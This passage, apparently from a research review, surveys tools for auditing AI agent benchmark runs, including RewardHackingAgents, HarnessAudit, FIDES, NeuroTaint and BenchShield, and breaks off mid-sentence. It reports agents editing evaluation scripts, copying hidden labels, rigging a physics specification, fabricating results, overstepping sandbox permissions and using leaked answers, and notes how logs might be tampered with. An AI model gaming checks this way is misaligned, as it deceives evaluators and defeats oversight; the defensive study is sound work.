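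Benchmark evaluators have an advantage here because they run the harness themselves, whereas users of these tools may not control the agent software. The harness can record which process it starts for each tool call and give every run its own identifier, which reduces guesswork. Some guesswork remains when the scaffold keeps one shell open throughout a run or the agent leaves a program running in the background.

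### Logging data access and recomputing the score

Atinafu and Cohen built RewardHackingAgents to detect two ways of inflating a score in machine-learning tasks. An agent can change the code that calculates or reports the score, or it can let the model it is training use data reserved for testing. Both are possible because the agent's workspace contains the training and evaluation scripts and the data.

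Every run starts with a fresh copy of the workspace. The agent proposes edits, and the harness applies and records them, then runs the training and evaluation scripts. The in-process log labels each file access as training data, validation data, test data, or a file that leaks test answers. In protected runs, the harness also recalculates the score with an untouched copy of the evaluation code kept outside the workspace.

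The system bases its verdict on three things: whether the evaluation script changed, whether training code tried to read test data, and whether the reported score differs from the trusted one. It treats a score difference alone as inconclusive, since the cause may be innocent.

The benchmark's three tasks are predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences. Atinafu and Cohen first used scripted attacks that attempted both forms of cheating, with 120 runs for each model and protection setting. The results were the same for both models.

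| Protection | Runs in which tampering affected the score | Runs in which training read test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Trusted scoring only | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Neither protection helped against the other kind of cheating. The zeros for tampering result from the design, because a protected run reports the trusted score whatever the agent does to the evaluation script. They show that the protection worked as intended, but they are not evidence that it discouraged agents from tampering.

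Two other agents were told only to improve the score. They tried to change the evaluation script in half of their runs. The log contained no attempts to read test data during training, but it can miss subprocesses. The rate of script changes may depend heavily on the agents' design. It was one half for both models, which would result if one agent always tried to edit the script and the other never did. The models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, are also small and old, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents.

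No control run produced a false alarm. But the control agent made no edits, so it couldn't have triggered the check for a changed evaluation script. A better test would include honest agents that edit the script for a good reason, such as fixing a bug.

Using both protections added about 2% to the median running time of the control runs. For the agents trying to improve the score, the settings with trusted scoring added roughly 25–31%, which Atinafu and Cohen attribute to additional checks and repeated evaluations. These figures compare protected runs with unprotected ones, and both were logged, so they don't measure how much time logging added.

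### Evidence the agent can't prepare for

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed HarnessAudit to check whether agents stay within their permissions while completing a task. The "harness" in the name refers to scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex. The benchmark has 210 tasks in eight areas, including finance, healthcare and software engineering. Most tasks require several agents with different roles to work together.

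Each task has hidden rules about which tools a role may use, which records it may open and what it may tell the other agents. For example, an agent handling a refund might be allowed to use the order database but not to open another customer's order. The system records every tool call and message in an append-only log and takes snapshots of the environment before and after the run. It loads the rules only after the run ends, so the agents can't adapt their behaviour to them. Fixed matching rules then identify most violations without a language model, and anyone with the log can repeat the audit.

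The researchers tested ten combinations of model and scaffold. High scores for completing tasks often did not come with high scores for respecting permissions. In the OpenClaw scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.74 for task completion but 0.34 for staying within its permissions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower for completion, at 0.56, but higher for permissions, at 0.77. In all ten combinations, agents did worst on access to records, usually because they used a suitable tool on the wrong record. The best overall score, which combines safety with completion, was 0.41 in the results table, although the paper's text gives 0.32.

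Some of these low scores reflect strict marking. Calling a tool that the agent's role doesn't need counts as a minor violation, even though the agent never sees the list of needed tools. Each minor violation takes 0.15 off the score for that category and each serious one takes off 0.30. Repeats count in full, so seven calls to unneeded tools reduce the score to zero. Agents that take more steps have more chances to lose points, which may account for part of the reported link between completing more and complying less.

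Liu and colleagues state that all the evidence comes from channels that agents cannot manipulate. This claim is most convincing for the 200 tasks outside software engineering, where agents work through tools that query or change a database. A tool-call log records almost everything they can do there, and it can be checked against the final database. The ten software tasks use real files and run real tests, so a program could do things that the log does not record.

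For Claude Code and Codex, HarnessAudit builds its log from session files that the scaffold itself wrote, so the log is only as trustworthy as those files. An agent whose tools can reach them might be able to change the evidence. An evaluator can reduce this risk by sending each entry to the host as soon as the scaffold writes it.

### Checking the code that an agent writes

A record that a program ran doesn't show that its result was correct. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that current benchmarks treat an agent's code as a transparent instrument when it is a source of noise. The recorders described above provide most of what an evaluator needs to check that code.

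The evaluator should first keep every version of the code the agent ran. An agent may rewrite a test program many times under the same name, and a snapshot at the end contains only the last version, so the recorder needs to save a copy each time a program starts. It can label each copy with a hash, a short string calculated from the contents that changes if the contents change. ExecWeave stores some of the material it captures this way.

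When an agent runs a Python script, the kernel may record only that Python started, with the script's name as an argument, so the recorder has to save the script and any of the agent's other files that the script loads. For compiled programs, it should also save the source code and compiler settings. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that compiler features and memory protections can interact with the agent's code and confuse the results.

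Next, the evaluator links each version to the process that ran it. The evaluator identifies the process by both its number and its start time, because the operating system reuses process numbers. The evaluator can then trace a result from the tool call through the source code and the compiled program to the process that produced it.

Finally, the evaluator tries to reproduce the finding in an environment that contains none of the agent's programs, by giving a fresh copy of the target the input that supposedly triggers the flaw. RewardHackingAgents similarly produces its trusted score by recalculating a result with code that the agent never touched.

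The BrokenBench agent discussed earlier passed because its faulty fuzz driver crashed. The tool-call log shows that the agent compiled the driver, ran it, received a crash message and reported a buffer overflow in the target. The system-call trace shows which version of the driver was running when the crash occurred.

This may not be enough to identify what caused the crash. A fuzz driver is often compiled into the same program as the function it tests, so the two share a process and either could have caused the crash. The evaluator can rebuild the driver from its saved source code with a memory checker, which reports the line that wrote outside its allotted memory. Here, that line is in the driver. The evaluator then gives the same input to the original target without the driver, and the target doesn't crash.

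If the evaluator has a repaired version of the target, they can also run the agent's driver and input against it. The crash should no longer occur if the known flaw caused it. A crash that still occurs has another cause, which could be the driver or a second, genuine flaw in the target, and the memory checker can help tell these apart. An agent that found a second flaw has made a real discovery, even if it didn't find the one the benchmark was testing for.

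A failed reproduction is weaker evidence than a successful one. Some crashes depend on timing or on how the system arranges memory, so the evaluator should try several times with the original compiler settings. A library can't run alone, so the evaluator has to write a driver for it. That driver may call the library differently and miss a real flaw, or have a bug of its own.

An agent may accidentally patch the flaw it is supposed to find. Comparing the target's hash before and after the run shows whether the target changed, and rerunning the agent's tests on a fresh copy shows whether they would have found the flaw.

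## How can outside information be marked and followed through an agent?

System-call and network records can show that an agent fetched a web page before it answered, but not whether the page contributed to the answer. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose tainting, their third level of introspection, to detect such contributions. They worry about both write-ups that give the solution outright and subtle hints that steer the agent towards it. The idea of tainting comes from taint tracking, which security researchers use on ordinary programs.

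### Taint tracking in ordinary programs

The user of a taint tracker first chooses the sources, where information of interest enters the program, and the sinks, where its arrival matters. On a phone, the contact list might be a source and the network connection a sink. The tracker labels everything that comes from a source. Whenever the program computes a new value, the tracker gives it the labels of all the values that went into it. If L(x) is the set of labels on x and y = f(x₁, …, xₙ), then

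L(y) = L(x₁) ∪ … ∪ L(xₙ).

Suppose a program reads a number a from a web page and a number b from a local file, then computes c = a + b and d = 2b. The tracker labels c with both sources and d with only the file. If the program submits d, its label shows that no data from the page went into the answer.

Information can also travel without being copied. If the program sets d to 1 when a is above 10 and to 0 otherwise, d reveals something about the page even though it contains none of the page's data. *SPA* (2026), a security design for agents that keep stored data between requests, covers such cases by giving every step inside a conditional branch the labels of the condition. Many practical trackers do not track these indirect flows. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give web browsers and TaintDroid, a smartphone tracker, as examples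 and argue that controlling such flows strictly would block too much ordinary work.

### Why labels spread through a language model

The union rule works because a program's code shows which values go into each calculation. But a language model produces each output from its whole context, including its instructions, the conversation so far and earlier tool results. The log doesn't show which parts affected the output, so to avoid missing any, a tracker has to give the output every label in the context.

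If an agent opens a labelled page at step 3 of a ten-step run, the page stays in the context, so everything the model writes from step 4 on carries its label, including the final answer. This happens even if the agent ignored the page. If the agent opens five labelled pages, the answer carries all five labels. The labels then show only which pages the agent opened, which the evaluator already knew from the log.

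Researchers call this overtainting or label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how far the design of a system can limit it. They simulated teams of agents, without a language model, on tasks of up to 20 linked tool calls, and measured the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran with one present. Spreading a task over more agents reduced this share. So did giving the agents direct links to each other, because labelled material then passed through fewer intermediaries. When four of the 20 calls were sensitive, routing all messages through a central agent raised the share by about five percentage points over the ideal layout. Labels still spread in the ideal layout, and some spread was inevitable because the simulation had no way to remove a label. Evaluators also have less freedom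 than system designers to change the layout, because reorganising an agent would change what its score measures.

Another option is to replace the yes-or-no label with a measure of influence. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) treats a model call as a channel that may pass on anything from none to all of its input. *GIF* (2026) estimates a passage's influence by slightly altering the numbers that represent it inside the model and measuring how much the output probabilities shift. Evaluators usually can't do this with a commercial model, because they have no access to its internals. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which messages influenced a response and regenerates it from those alone, so the new response needs only their labels. This suits a live system, but in an audit it would replace the response that the evaluator wanted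 to check.

Searching the answer for text copied from a page errs in the other direction. It finds a patch the agent reproduced word for word, but can miss one the agent rewrote with different names and structure. It would also have missed the BrowseComp answers that Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted, because the encrypted text didn't resemble them. Comparing meanings instead of words helps with paraphrase, but *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), which concerns leaks of private data, warns that such comparisons fail on short or restructured outputs. Many benchmark answers are a single word or number. The paper's system has a separate language model read the labelled records and the proposed output and decide whether the output reveals the records.

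### How FIDES limits the spread

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES to protect agents from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. FIDES is a planner, the part of a scaffold that decides whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. It gives each piece of information two labels, one for who may see it and one for whether its source is trusted. It limits overtainting by keeping labelled text out of the model's context where possible.

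Suppose a user asks an agent to send the three latest emails in her inbox to a colleague. In an ordinary scaffold, the emails enter the conversation and the model copies them into a message. Anyone could have written those emails, so the conversation becomes untrusted, and so does the agent's decision to send the message.

In FIDES, the planner detects that the emails have a stricter label than the conversation. It stores them in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model then calls the messaging tool with that name, and the planner replaces it with the emails just before the call runs. The model decided to send the message and chose the recipient without reading the emails, so only the text of the message is untrusted.

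This doesn't work when the agent has to read the text to decide what to do. The planner can then add the text to the conversation, which takes on the text's label, or pass it to a separate model that has no tools and can return only a value of a predefined type. FIDES includes the type in the label. A yes-or-no result can carry only one bit of information from the untrusted text, while free text can carry any amount. Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy and blocks the call if it violates the policy.

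With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. With the checks on, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic labelling planner with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, it completed 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic planner, which Costa and colleagues attribute to FIDES's extra complexity.

On a benchmark, FIDES could narrow down which pages an answer came from. If an agent fetched ten pages and had the separate model extract a date from one of them, the date would carry only that page's label. But the evaluator would have to run the agent inside FIDES, so the score would describe the model in that scaffold. FIDES's guarantee also covers only direct flows of data, not a page's effect on which tools the agent calls and in what order.

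### How NeuroTaint looks for influence

Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, presented a different approach in April 2026. Their system, NeuroTaint, works mainly from the log after the run. It builds a graph that links each tool result to later steps, including text that the agent stored in memory and retrieved in another session. For each sink, it takes the sources that could have reached it and applies four checks in turn:

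- It looks for a random marker that it added to the source text when the tool returned it.
- It measures the longest sequence shared by the source and the output, as a proportion of the shorter of the two.
- It compares the meaning of the whole source with the meaning of the output, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning).
- It splits the source into short chunks and compares each with the output, so that one relevant paragraph in a long page still counts.

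If these checks find nothing, NeuroTaint assesses whether the source affected the agent's decision without leaving any text behind. For example, a web page might lead an agent to use a different tool. NeuroTaint replaces the source with neutral text such as "No relevant information found" and has a language model predict whether the agent would still have taken the same action. If the model predicts that it would not, NeuroTaint reports an influence. The published prompt calls only for a prediction, not for rerunning the agent. The model also rates its confidence, but Cai and colleagues say this rating is not a calibrated probability.

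To test NeuroTaint, its developers created TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios spread evenly over 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, content from a source is meant to reach or influence a sink. In the other half, it is not, although the source and sink may both appear in the run. The agent model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model. Each scenario ran five times, and a detection counted if the system flagged at least three of the runs.

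| System | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 | False alarms in 200 negative scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 0.921 | 0.935 | 0.928 | 16 |
| FIDES | 0.505 | 0.540 | 0.522 | 106 |

A system that flagged scenarios at random would have a precision of about 0.5, so FIDES did no better than chance. It flagged 94 of 140 scenarios in which the source and sink were both present but unconnected, which is overtainting. The comparison puts FIDES at a disadvantage, though, because Costa and colleagues built it to enforce rules during a run, whereas Cai and colleagues used it as a detector. It also flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, which account for 40 of its 92 misses.

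NeuroTaint's precision would probably be much lower on a benchmark that involves searching the web. In 14 of TaintBench's negative scenarios, the output resembles the source only because they share a topic. NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14, but they make up only 3.5% of the benchmark, so they barely affect the overall figures. An agent researching a question mostly reads pages about that question, and a correct answer will resemble them. Short answers make this worse because the overlap check divides by the length of the shorter text, so a one-word answer gets the maximum score against any page containing that word.

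Sensitivity fell to 0.547 when Claude Opus 4.6 was the agent. Cai and colleagues suggest that stronger models block some planted attacks before they reach the sink. TaintBench still counts those scenarios as positive, so the lower figure could reflect flows that NeuroTaint missed, flows that never happened, or both. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang and colleagues list the FIDES and NeuroTaint papers as preprints without peer review, and advise more caution about findings in this area than about better-established ones.

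### From stopping attacks to checking scores

FIDES and NeuroTaint are security tools that look for untrusted text influencing risky actions, such as sending an email or executing code. Those actions are their sinks. To validate a score, an evaluator would instead make the submitted answer the sink and treat anything that might reveal the solution as a source.

Overtainting, or labeling too much information as coming from outside, can be a bigger problem for a score audit than for a security tool. A security tool that overtaints blocks some harmless actions, which may be acceptable if it stops attacks. But if a score audit labels every answer, auditors can't use the labels to separate copied answers from honest ones.

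FIDES labels a page by whether its origin is trusted, which could miss a leaked answer key that is accurate and comes from a reputable site. Labels for an audit need to record instead what a page contains and how it relates to the benchmark.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang and colleagues labelled pages in this way for agents answering medical questions. They matched web addresses against patterns for sites that host benchmarks or exam questions, and measured how much of the question appeared on each page. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, then judged whether the page revealed the answer. On one set of questions, the model found 83.3% of the leaks that people had identified and raised no false alarms. On another set, people checked only the model's flags and found that 94.85% were correct.

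The researchers then compared the agent's tentative answers just before and after it encountered each kind of leak. These are the results for MedMCQA, the set with the most leaks.

| What the agent encountered | Times | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link to a site that may host the benchmark | 7,543 | 28% | 17% |
| A page with the question or its source | 569 | 14% | 26% |
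| A page with the question and the answer | 769 | 19% | 79% |

Wang and colleagues counted a missing tentative answer as wrong, so some of the low "before" figures come from agents that had not yet chosen an answer. Still, accuracy rose enough after agents saw an answer to suggest that they often used it. Links to suspicious sites were far more common and did not improve the tentative answers, so an audit that treated every such link as cheating would flag many runs that gained nothing.

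### Canaries

A canary is a random marker that, if it reappears elsewhere, shows that a person or program read the place where it was planted. Benchmark developers have long put canaries in their datasets so that companies training models can find and exclude files that contain them. Researchers can also check whether a model reproduces a canary, which would suggest that it was trained on the dataset. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend also planting canaries in anything an agent might read to cheat during a run. In BrokenBench, an evaluator could put one in the answer file on the host. If the agent reproduced it, the evaluator would know that the agent had read the file and that its score could no longer be trusted.

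A marker with b random bits has 2^b possible values, so the chance of guessing it in one attempt is 2^−b. The example marker in the NeuroTaint paper has eight random hexadecimal digits, or 32 bits, which makes the chance about one in 4.3 billion. If an auditor checks n strings, the chance of an accidental match is at most n × 2^−b. For a million strings, this limit is about one in 4,300 with 32 bits and one in 18 trillion with 64.

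A match is strong evidence that the agent received the marker, but the agent may have received it innocently. The harness could have copied it into the instructions by mistake, or the model could have learned an old marker during training. The evaluator can rule out the second explanation by generating a new marker for every run.

A missing marker is only weak evidence that an agent did not read the answer file, because an agent that copies an answer has no reason to copy the random string beside it. Suppose agents read the file in 10% of runs and repeat the marker in a fifth of those. They would still have read the file in 8 of every 98 runs without the marker, or about 8%. Searching the tool results as well as the answer would catch more of these runs, since the marker appears in the tool results whenever a command prints the whole file. If a program reads the file without printing it,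 only the system-call record will show this.

Other people may also remove the marker. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) found copies of two benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Third parties had removed the canary from these copies, so a filter that relied on it would let them through.

Evaluators can mark pages from websites they don't control by having the harness add a marker to each page before passing it to the agent, as NeuroTaint does. This method detected all 15 TaintBench flows designed for it, but in those scenarios the agent was meant to copy the marker exactly.

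A canary match shows that the agent read the marked text, but not that it used it. An agent might search every file for a function name, print the canary by accident, and then solve the task itself. An evaluator could get better evidence of use by planting a decoy, a plausible but wrong answer. An honest solver would be very unlikely to reach the same answer, so an agent that submitted it would almost certainly have taken it from the planted text.

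### Removing the source and running again

As with the leaked SWE-bench fixes, the evaluator can measure a source's effect by taking it away. The evaluator runs the same task many times with the source available and many times without it, then compares the success rates. If the agent passes a proportion p₁ of n₁ runs with the source and p₀ of n₀ runs without it, the estimated effect is p₁ − p₀, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of

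(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀].

For example, suppose a public write-up describes the flaw in one BrokenBench program. The agent passes 16 of 20 runs when it can reach the write-up and 9 of 20 when it can't. The estimated effect is 80% − 45% = 35 percentage points, with an interval from about 7 to 63. The write-up probably helps, but the evaluator can't tell whether it helps a little or a lot. If the agent instead passed four of five runs with the write-up and two of five without it, the estimate would be 40 points and the interval would run from roughly −15 to 95, which is compatible with no effect.

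This test measures the effect on the task as a whole but doesn't identify which runs depended on the write-up. In the example, the agent would have achieved 45 of every 80 passes without help, on the central estimate. The evaluator still has to read the transcripts to find out in which runs the agent opened the write-up and what it did with it.

Removing a source can also have side effects. Blocking GitHub hides documentation along with leaked fixes, and the agent may waste steps on error messages or find the same material elsewhere. Replacing a page with a neutral one in the same format would disturb the run less than returning an error. The evaluator should run the agent with and without the source over the same period, since websites and search results change.

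An agent can encounter many leaked answers and gain almost nothing from them. In their contamination study, Wang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini Deep Research agent 100 medical exam questions from MedQA. For 60 of them, the agent visited pages containing both the question and the answer. Yet it scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks can have added very little. An audit based on exposure would have cast doubt on all 60 answers, though the agent could evidently give most of them without searching.

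### Benchmark answers on Hugging Face

In 2025, Han and colleagues at Scale AI ran a larger removal experiment. They tested three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, 2,500 expert-written questions), SimpleQA (4,326 short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They counted an attempt as contaminated if the agent's sources included a Hugging Face copy of the benchmark. This happened in about 3.4% of attempts on HLE, 1% on SimpleQA and 2–4% on GPQA. In one HLE log, the agent found the listed answer and chose it over its own calculation.

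The researchers detected these copies with a text search of the web addresses. For HLE, any Hugging Face address containing the letters "hle" counted, so a page by a user called "ashley" would match. The search also missed copies on any other site. The rates are therefore rough, and probably too low as a measure of all leaks.

On HLE, one agent's accuracy was more than 10 percentage points higher on contaminated questions than on the rest, and another's was 20 points higher. The contaminated questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. They had selected these questions by what the agent retrieved, not by whether it answered correctly. This makes the drop better evidence than the one on SWE-Bench Pro, where the agent had already solved every repeated task.

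With Hugging Face blocked, the Sonar Deep Research agent also did worse on the contaminated GPQA questions. The leak had seemed harmless in the first comparison, where agents did no better on contaminated questions than on the others. The contaminated questions may have been harder than average, so that the leak only brought the agent's accuracy up to its usual level.

The effect on the overall HLE score was small, about half a point if accuracy falls by 15 percentage points on 3.4% of answers. Han and colleagues argue that this can still matter for rankings, because OpenAI's o3 led o4-mini on HLE by only 2.2%.

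They also tried limiting the search to pages dated before each benchmark's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, which suggests that later pages, such as copies and discussions of the questions, had helped. But both scores stayed well above those without any search, so much of the benefit seems to have come from older material. The filter depends on information supplied with each page, and it may have let undated pages through.

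These results apply to Perplexity's agents in mid-2025. The researchers also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but these almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. The researchers suspect these agents' tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

### When is looking something up legitimate?

Han and colleagues count a clue as contamination only if it derives from the benchmark itself. An agent can therefore use an encyclopedia article to answer an HLE question, but not a reposted copy of the question and its answer. This rule lets agents use the web without letting them copy answers. But benchmark developers often base questions on existing web pages, so the original page may give the answer directly without deriving from the benchmark. A date filter won't remove that page either, because the page is older than the benchmark.

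This can be hard to judge, as with PubMedQA, a set of questions based on articles in the medical database PubMed. Wang and colleagues tested an agent from the company Valyu that appears to search curated sources such as PubMed. They found no leaks on MedQA but a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA. The original PubMedQA test gives the solver the abstract of the relevant article along with the question, so an agent that finds the article has found material the test would normally provide, although the article may also state the conclusion. Finding it seems legitimate if the score is meant to measure how well the agent answers questions using the medical literature, but the article is a leak if the score is meant to measure what the agent can work out unaided.

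The same applies to security benchmarks. An agent that reads a general description of buffer overflows is only doing what professional testers do. But if it passes after reading a write-up of the exact flaw in the program under test, the result is evidence only that it can use known solutions, as with a copied patch.

Han and colleagues recommend testing search agents on benchmarks designed for finding information, such as BrowseComp. HLE and similar tests do not measure how well an agent searches. On BrowseComp, the task is to find a page that states the fact, and only the answer key and copies of it are off limits.

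A label that reaches the answer can also count in the agent's favour. In the citation check described at the start, a trace from Crossref's results to the answer would be evidence that the agent followed some of the task's guidance instead of guessing. It would not be evidence that the agent's conclusion was justified.

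## How can the separate records be combined into a judgement on one run?

The evaluator has to combine the transcript, the system-call record and the label on a web page to judge whether a pass is valid, because each settles only part of the question. *BenchShield*, published in September 2026 by researchers at Dartmouth College, UC Berkeley and elsewhere, describes a system that does this. The system works inside BenchFlow, open-source software for running agent evaluations. It looks for improper routes that a task leaves open, records whether the agent took one, and gives each run one of four verdicts.

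One of its examples is a task from version 3 of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The agent receives noisy billing records from a telecom company and has to group those that belong to the same customer. The grader has the correct groupings, or labels, which are hidden from the agent. The benchmark's developers allow internet access but tell agents not to look online for solutions to the specific task. Two agents scored 1.00 on this task. One wrote a program that worked out the groups from the records. The other found the task's public source repository, downloaded the hidden labels and converted them into the required format.

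### Six stages and seven conditions

BenchShield divides every evaluation into the same six stages. The harness sets up or resets the environment, the agent works, and the harness hands the agent's submission to the grader. The grader then computes the outcome, and the harness collects the score and releases logs or feedback, which may reach the agent in a later run.

The researchers worked out which boundary each known way of cheating a benchmark crosses. They grouped failures that cross the same boundary and need the same evidence and repair, which gave seven conditions.

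| Condition | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| I1: observation | Protected information stays hidden from the agent | The agent reads the hidden answers |
| I2: authority | The agent can't control anything that belongs to the grader | The agent edits the test program |
| I3: handoff | The agent's work reaches the grader only as declared submissions | An undeclared file enters the grader's input |
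| I4: reward provenance | The score comes from the trusted grader | The harness reads the score from a file the agent can write |
| I5: failure handling | Crashes, timeouts and malformed output never count as passes | The grader crashes and the harness records a pass |
| I6: release and reset | Nothing protected or out of date carries over into a later run | Files from the previous run are still there |
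| I7: semantic adequacy | What the grader accepts amounts to doing the task as intended | A copied answer passes |

The first six conditions are structural, and software can check them from records of who read, changed or passed on what. The seventh, I7, depends on what the accepted result means. In the BrokenBench example, the agent whose own fuzz driver crashed would meet all six structural conditions and fail only I7, because the grader accepts any crash.

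The researchers wrote the structural conditions in TLA+, a language for specifying systems, and had a program explore the states the model could reach. The program had to find no violations in the safe configurations and an example of a violation in each unsafe one. At least one honest way to get a score also had to remain possible, since a system that blocked everything would be trivially safe. This tests whether the rules work together, but not whether a real sandbox enforces them.

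### Finding open routes before the run

BenchShield starts with a configuration called a task binding, which specifies what each file and connection in a task is for. For the billing task, the binding lists the records as visible to the agent and the labels as belonging to the grader. It allows network access but forbids using the published copy of the labels. The only permitted submission is the file of customer groups, which is marked for later review of whether the agent inferred the groups from the records or copied them. BenchShield can derive a basic binding from the task's settings, so developers don't have to write one by hand.

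The system then applies taint tracking to the task package. It uses four labels, for agent control, protected information, failures and stale data, and passes them along every operation that the package and sandbox permit. It assumes that the agent may do anything its permissions allow, so it doesn't have to trace the labels through the language model. If a label can reach somewhere it shouldn't, the task is exposed. In the billing task, the protected-information label can travel from the public repository over the open network to the agent, which breaks I1.

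Content keeps its label even when it is sent by a permitted route. In another Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language whose software checks proofs automatically. The grader rebuilt the submitted proof from scratch in a separate environment, but the source code included a setting that switched off part of the check, and an invalid proof scored 1.00. The agent was supposed to submit this file, but BenchShield can still report the route because executable content keeps its agent-control label after the handoff.

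Some facts about a package, such as whether a setup file contains an answer, are hard to extract with rules, so language models read the package to find them. The models can add routes to the map but can't remove any.

The researchers compared the map with exploits that people had already documented. With five trials combined, BenchShield found every step of 77–100% of the exploits, depending on the benchmark. A single trial averaged 66–95%. BenchShield was worse at naming the specific channel the agent had used, scoring 43–78% with the trials combined. It cost about $2 per task. These percentages measure only how many real routes the system found, not how many of its reported routes are false.

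### Testing whether the agent took one

During a run, BenchShield turns its records into six kinds of event: a resource became visible to someone, someone changed a resource, a submission went to the grader, the grader ran on certain inputs, the harness read a score from a certain source, or the harness released something. Each event updates the state of the run, and software compares that state with the structural conditions. Because the events are in order, it is possible to tell whether an early change contributed to a later score. For example, the agent in the Lean task also tried to alter a store of previously built files, then gave up. That edit never entered the submission, so it did not cause the pass.

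In the billing task, the recorded events alone don't show whether the run was a shortcut. The copied groups are in a file with the right name and format, and it reaches the grader by the permitted route, so the answer depends on what the downloaded files were. BenchShield sends such questions to language-model auditors. Each auditor receives only the evidence for its own question, such as the outside connections or the submitted files, and doesn't see the others' conclusions. An auditor's label can flag the run but can't change the recorded events.

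Downloading a file also doesn't prove that the agent used it. *EnvOS* (2026), which describes a system for auditing agents that operate computers, separately records that a server sent a page and that the model received it, and treats neither record as evidence that the agent used the page. In the billing run, the evidence of use is that the agent converted the downloaded labels into its submission.

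BenchShield reports the score separately from its verdict on the run:

- **Checked** means that the required evidence is there and the task and the run passed every check that applied.
- **VectorExposed** means that the task leaves an improper route open, but nothing shows that the agent tried it.
- **AgentViolation** means that the evidence shows the agent trying or using a forbidden route.
- **Inconclusive** means that evidence is missing or contradictory, or that the system met something it doesn't recognise or support.

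The agent that downloaded the labels receives AgentViolation, and its recorded score remains 1.00. The agent that worked from the records could also have accessed the labels, so by these definitions it would receive VectorExposed, which is a warning about the task rather than a finding against the agent.

A run can be labelled AgentViolation even if its score isn't too high. In a task from SkillsBench, a benchmark of agents working with supplied guidance, an agent couldn't open a locked folder of reference material. It then used the service that manages the sandbox to place a file in an output folder it had no permission to write to. The grader rejected the file and the agent scored zero, but *BenchShield* counts the attempt as a violation. The check of the task package had missed this channel because the service belongs to the sandbox and no file in the package mentions it.

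Shao and colleagues' auditing system, HackDetect, uses a different threshold, counting an agent's shortcut as misleading only if the grader gave credit for the outcome. Copying exposed answers would not count if the agent scored zero. HackDetect's definition is useful for checking whether a score is inflated, and BenchShield's for studying how the agent behaves.

The definition of AgentViolation doesn't quite match BenchShield's published algorithm, which returns Inconclusive as soon as a structural condition fails.

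### When the submission is the main evidence

In two of *BenchShield*'s cases, no action in the transcript crossed a structural boundary. In one, the agent had to write a program that makes a simulated two-legged robot walk, jump and run. The program also changed the robot's specification to make the robot almost weightless, so nearly any movement would pass the physics test. This change happened only when the grader ran the program, so even a complete system-call trace would have shown the grader making it.

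The auditor responsible for submissions received the program and the history of its edits. One revision is hard to explain as an accident, because in it the agent fixed the code that locates the specification so that the tampering would work during grading.

The other task was to write a program that marks answers to mathematics problems, run a given language model on the problems, and report the model's accuracy. The agent's marking program had memorised the visible examples and tried to obtain the expected verdict from the software that called it. The agent had also made up the model's results from the correct answers. During the run it had only written files in its own workspace, as the task required, but the contents of those files showed the violation.

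Both verdicts rest on a language model's judgement under I7. To limit false accusations, BenchShield attributes a semantic problem to the task unless an auditor cites specific evidence that the agent is responsible. A person can look up the cited edits and disagree. The BrokenBench agent that misread its own crash would presumably benefit from this default, since it did not mean to mislead the grader.

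### The corpus of 456 runs

The researchers tested the system on runs that people had labelled. They drew on public collections of 23,648 runs from SkillsBench and 7,834 from ClawsBench, which tests agents on simulated office services, and on the automated checks that Terminal-Bench 3's maintainers publish. They used only runs with complete records, including the task package and what the grader had received. For each run, one person proposed a label and three annotators reviewed it independently. *BenchShield* doesn't report how often the annotators agreed. Of the 456 judged runs, 314 (69%) contained reward hacking.

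This 69% is not an estimate of how often agents cheat, because the 456 runs are not representative of the original pool of over 31,000. SkillsBench and ClawsBench make up almost all of that pool but supplied only 73 of the 456 runs, while Terminal-Bench 3 supplied 383. The corpus also includes exploits that researchers had deliberately elicited. The 62 confirmed cases from SkillsBench and ClawsBench amount to 0.2% of the runs in those two collections, which is a lower bound because nobody judged the rest.

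The corpus is more useful for showing how exploits develop. The annotators marked when each one began and succeeded. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run and the median first success at 76%, usually after legitimate work. An evaluator who inspects only the starting environment and the final answer would miss those attempts. The selection of runs may affect these figures too, since it favoured exploits that left enough evidence to judge.

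Many exploits also crossed more than one boundary. The annotators could identify separate first and last steps in 110 cases, and in 106 of these the two steps broke different conditions. The most common combination, with 24 cases, began with control of something that belonged to the grader (I2) and ended with a score from an untrusted source (I4). A recorder at a single boundary would capture only part of such an exploit.

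### How often the verdicts were right

For the main test, the researchers chose 60 tasks on which the check of the package could not establish whether the agent was responsible for the exploit, so that a verdict required evidence from the run. They planned three runs for each task: an honest run with no open route, an honest run with one, and an exploit. Of these 180 combinations, which *BenchShield* calls cells, 36 were impossible to create or start. The other 144 gave these verdicts:

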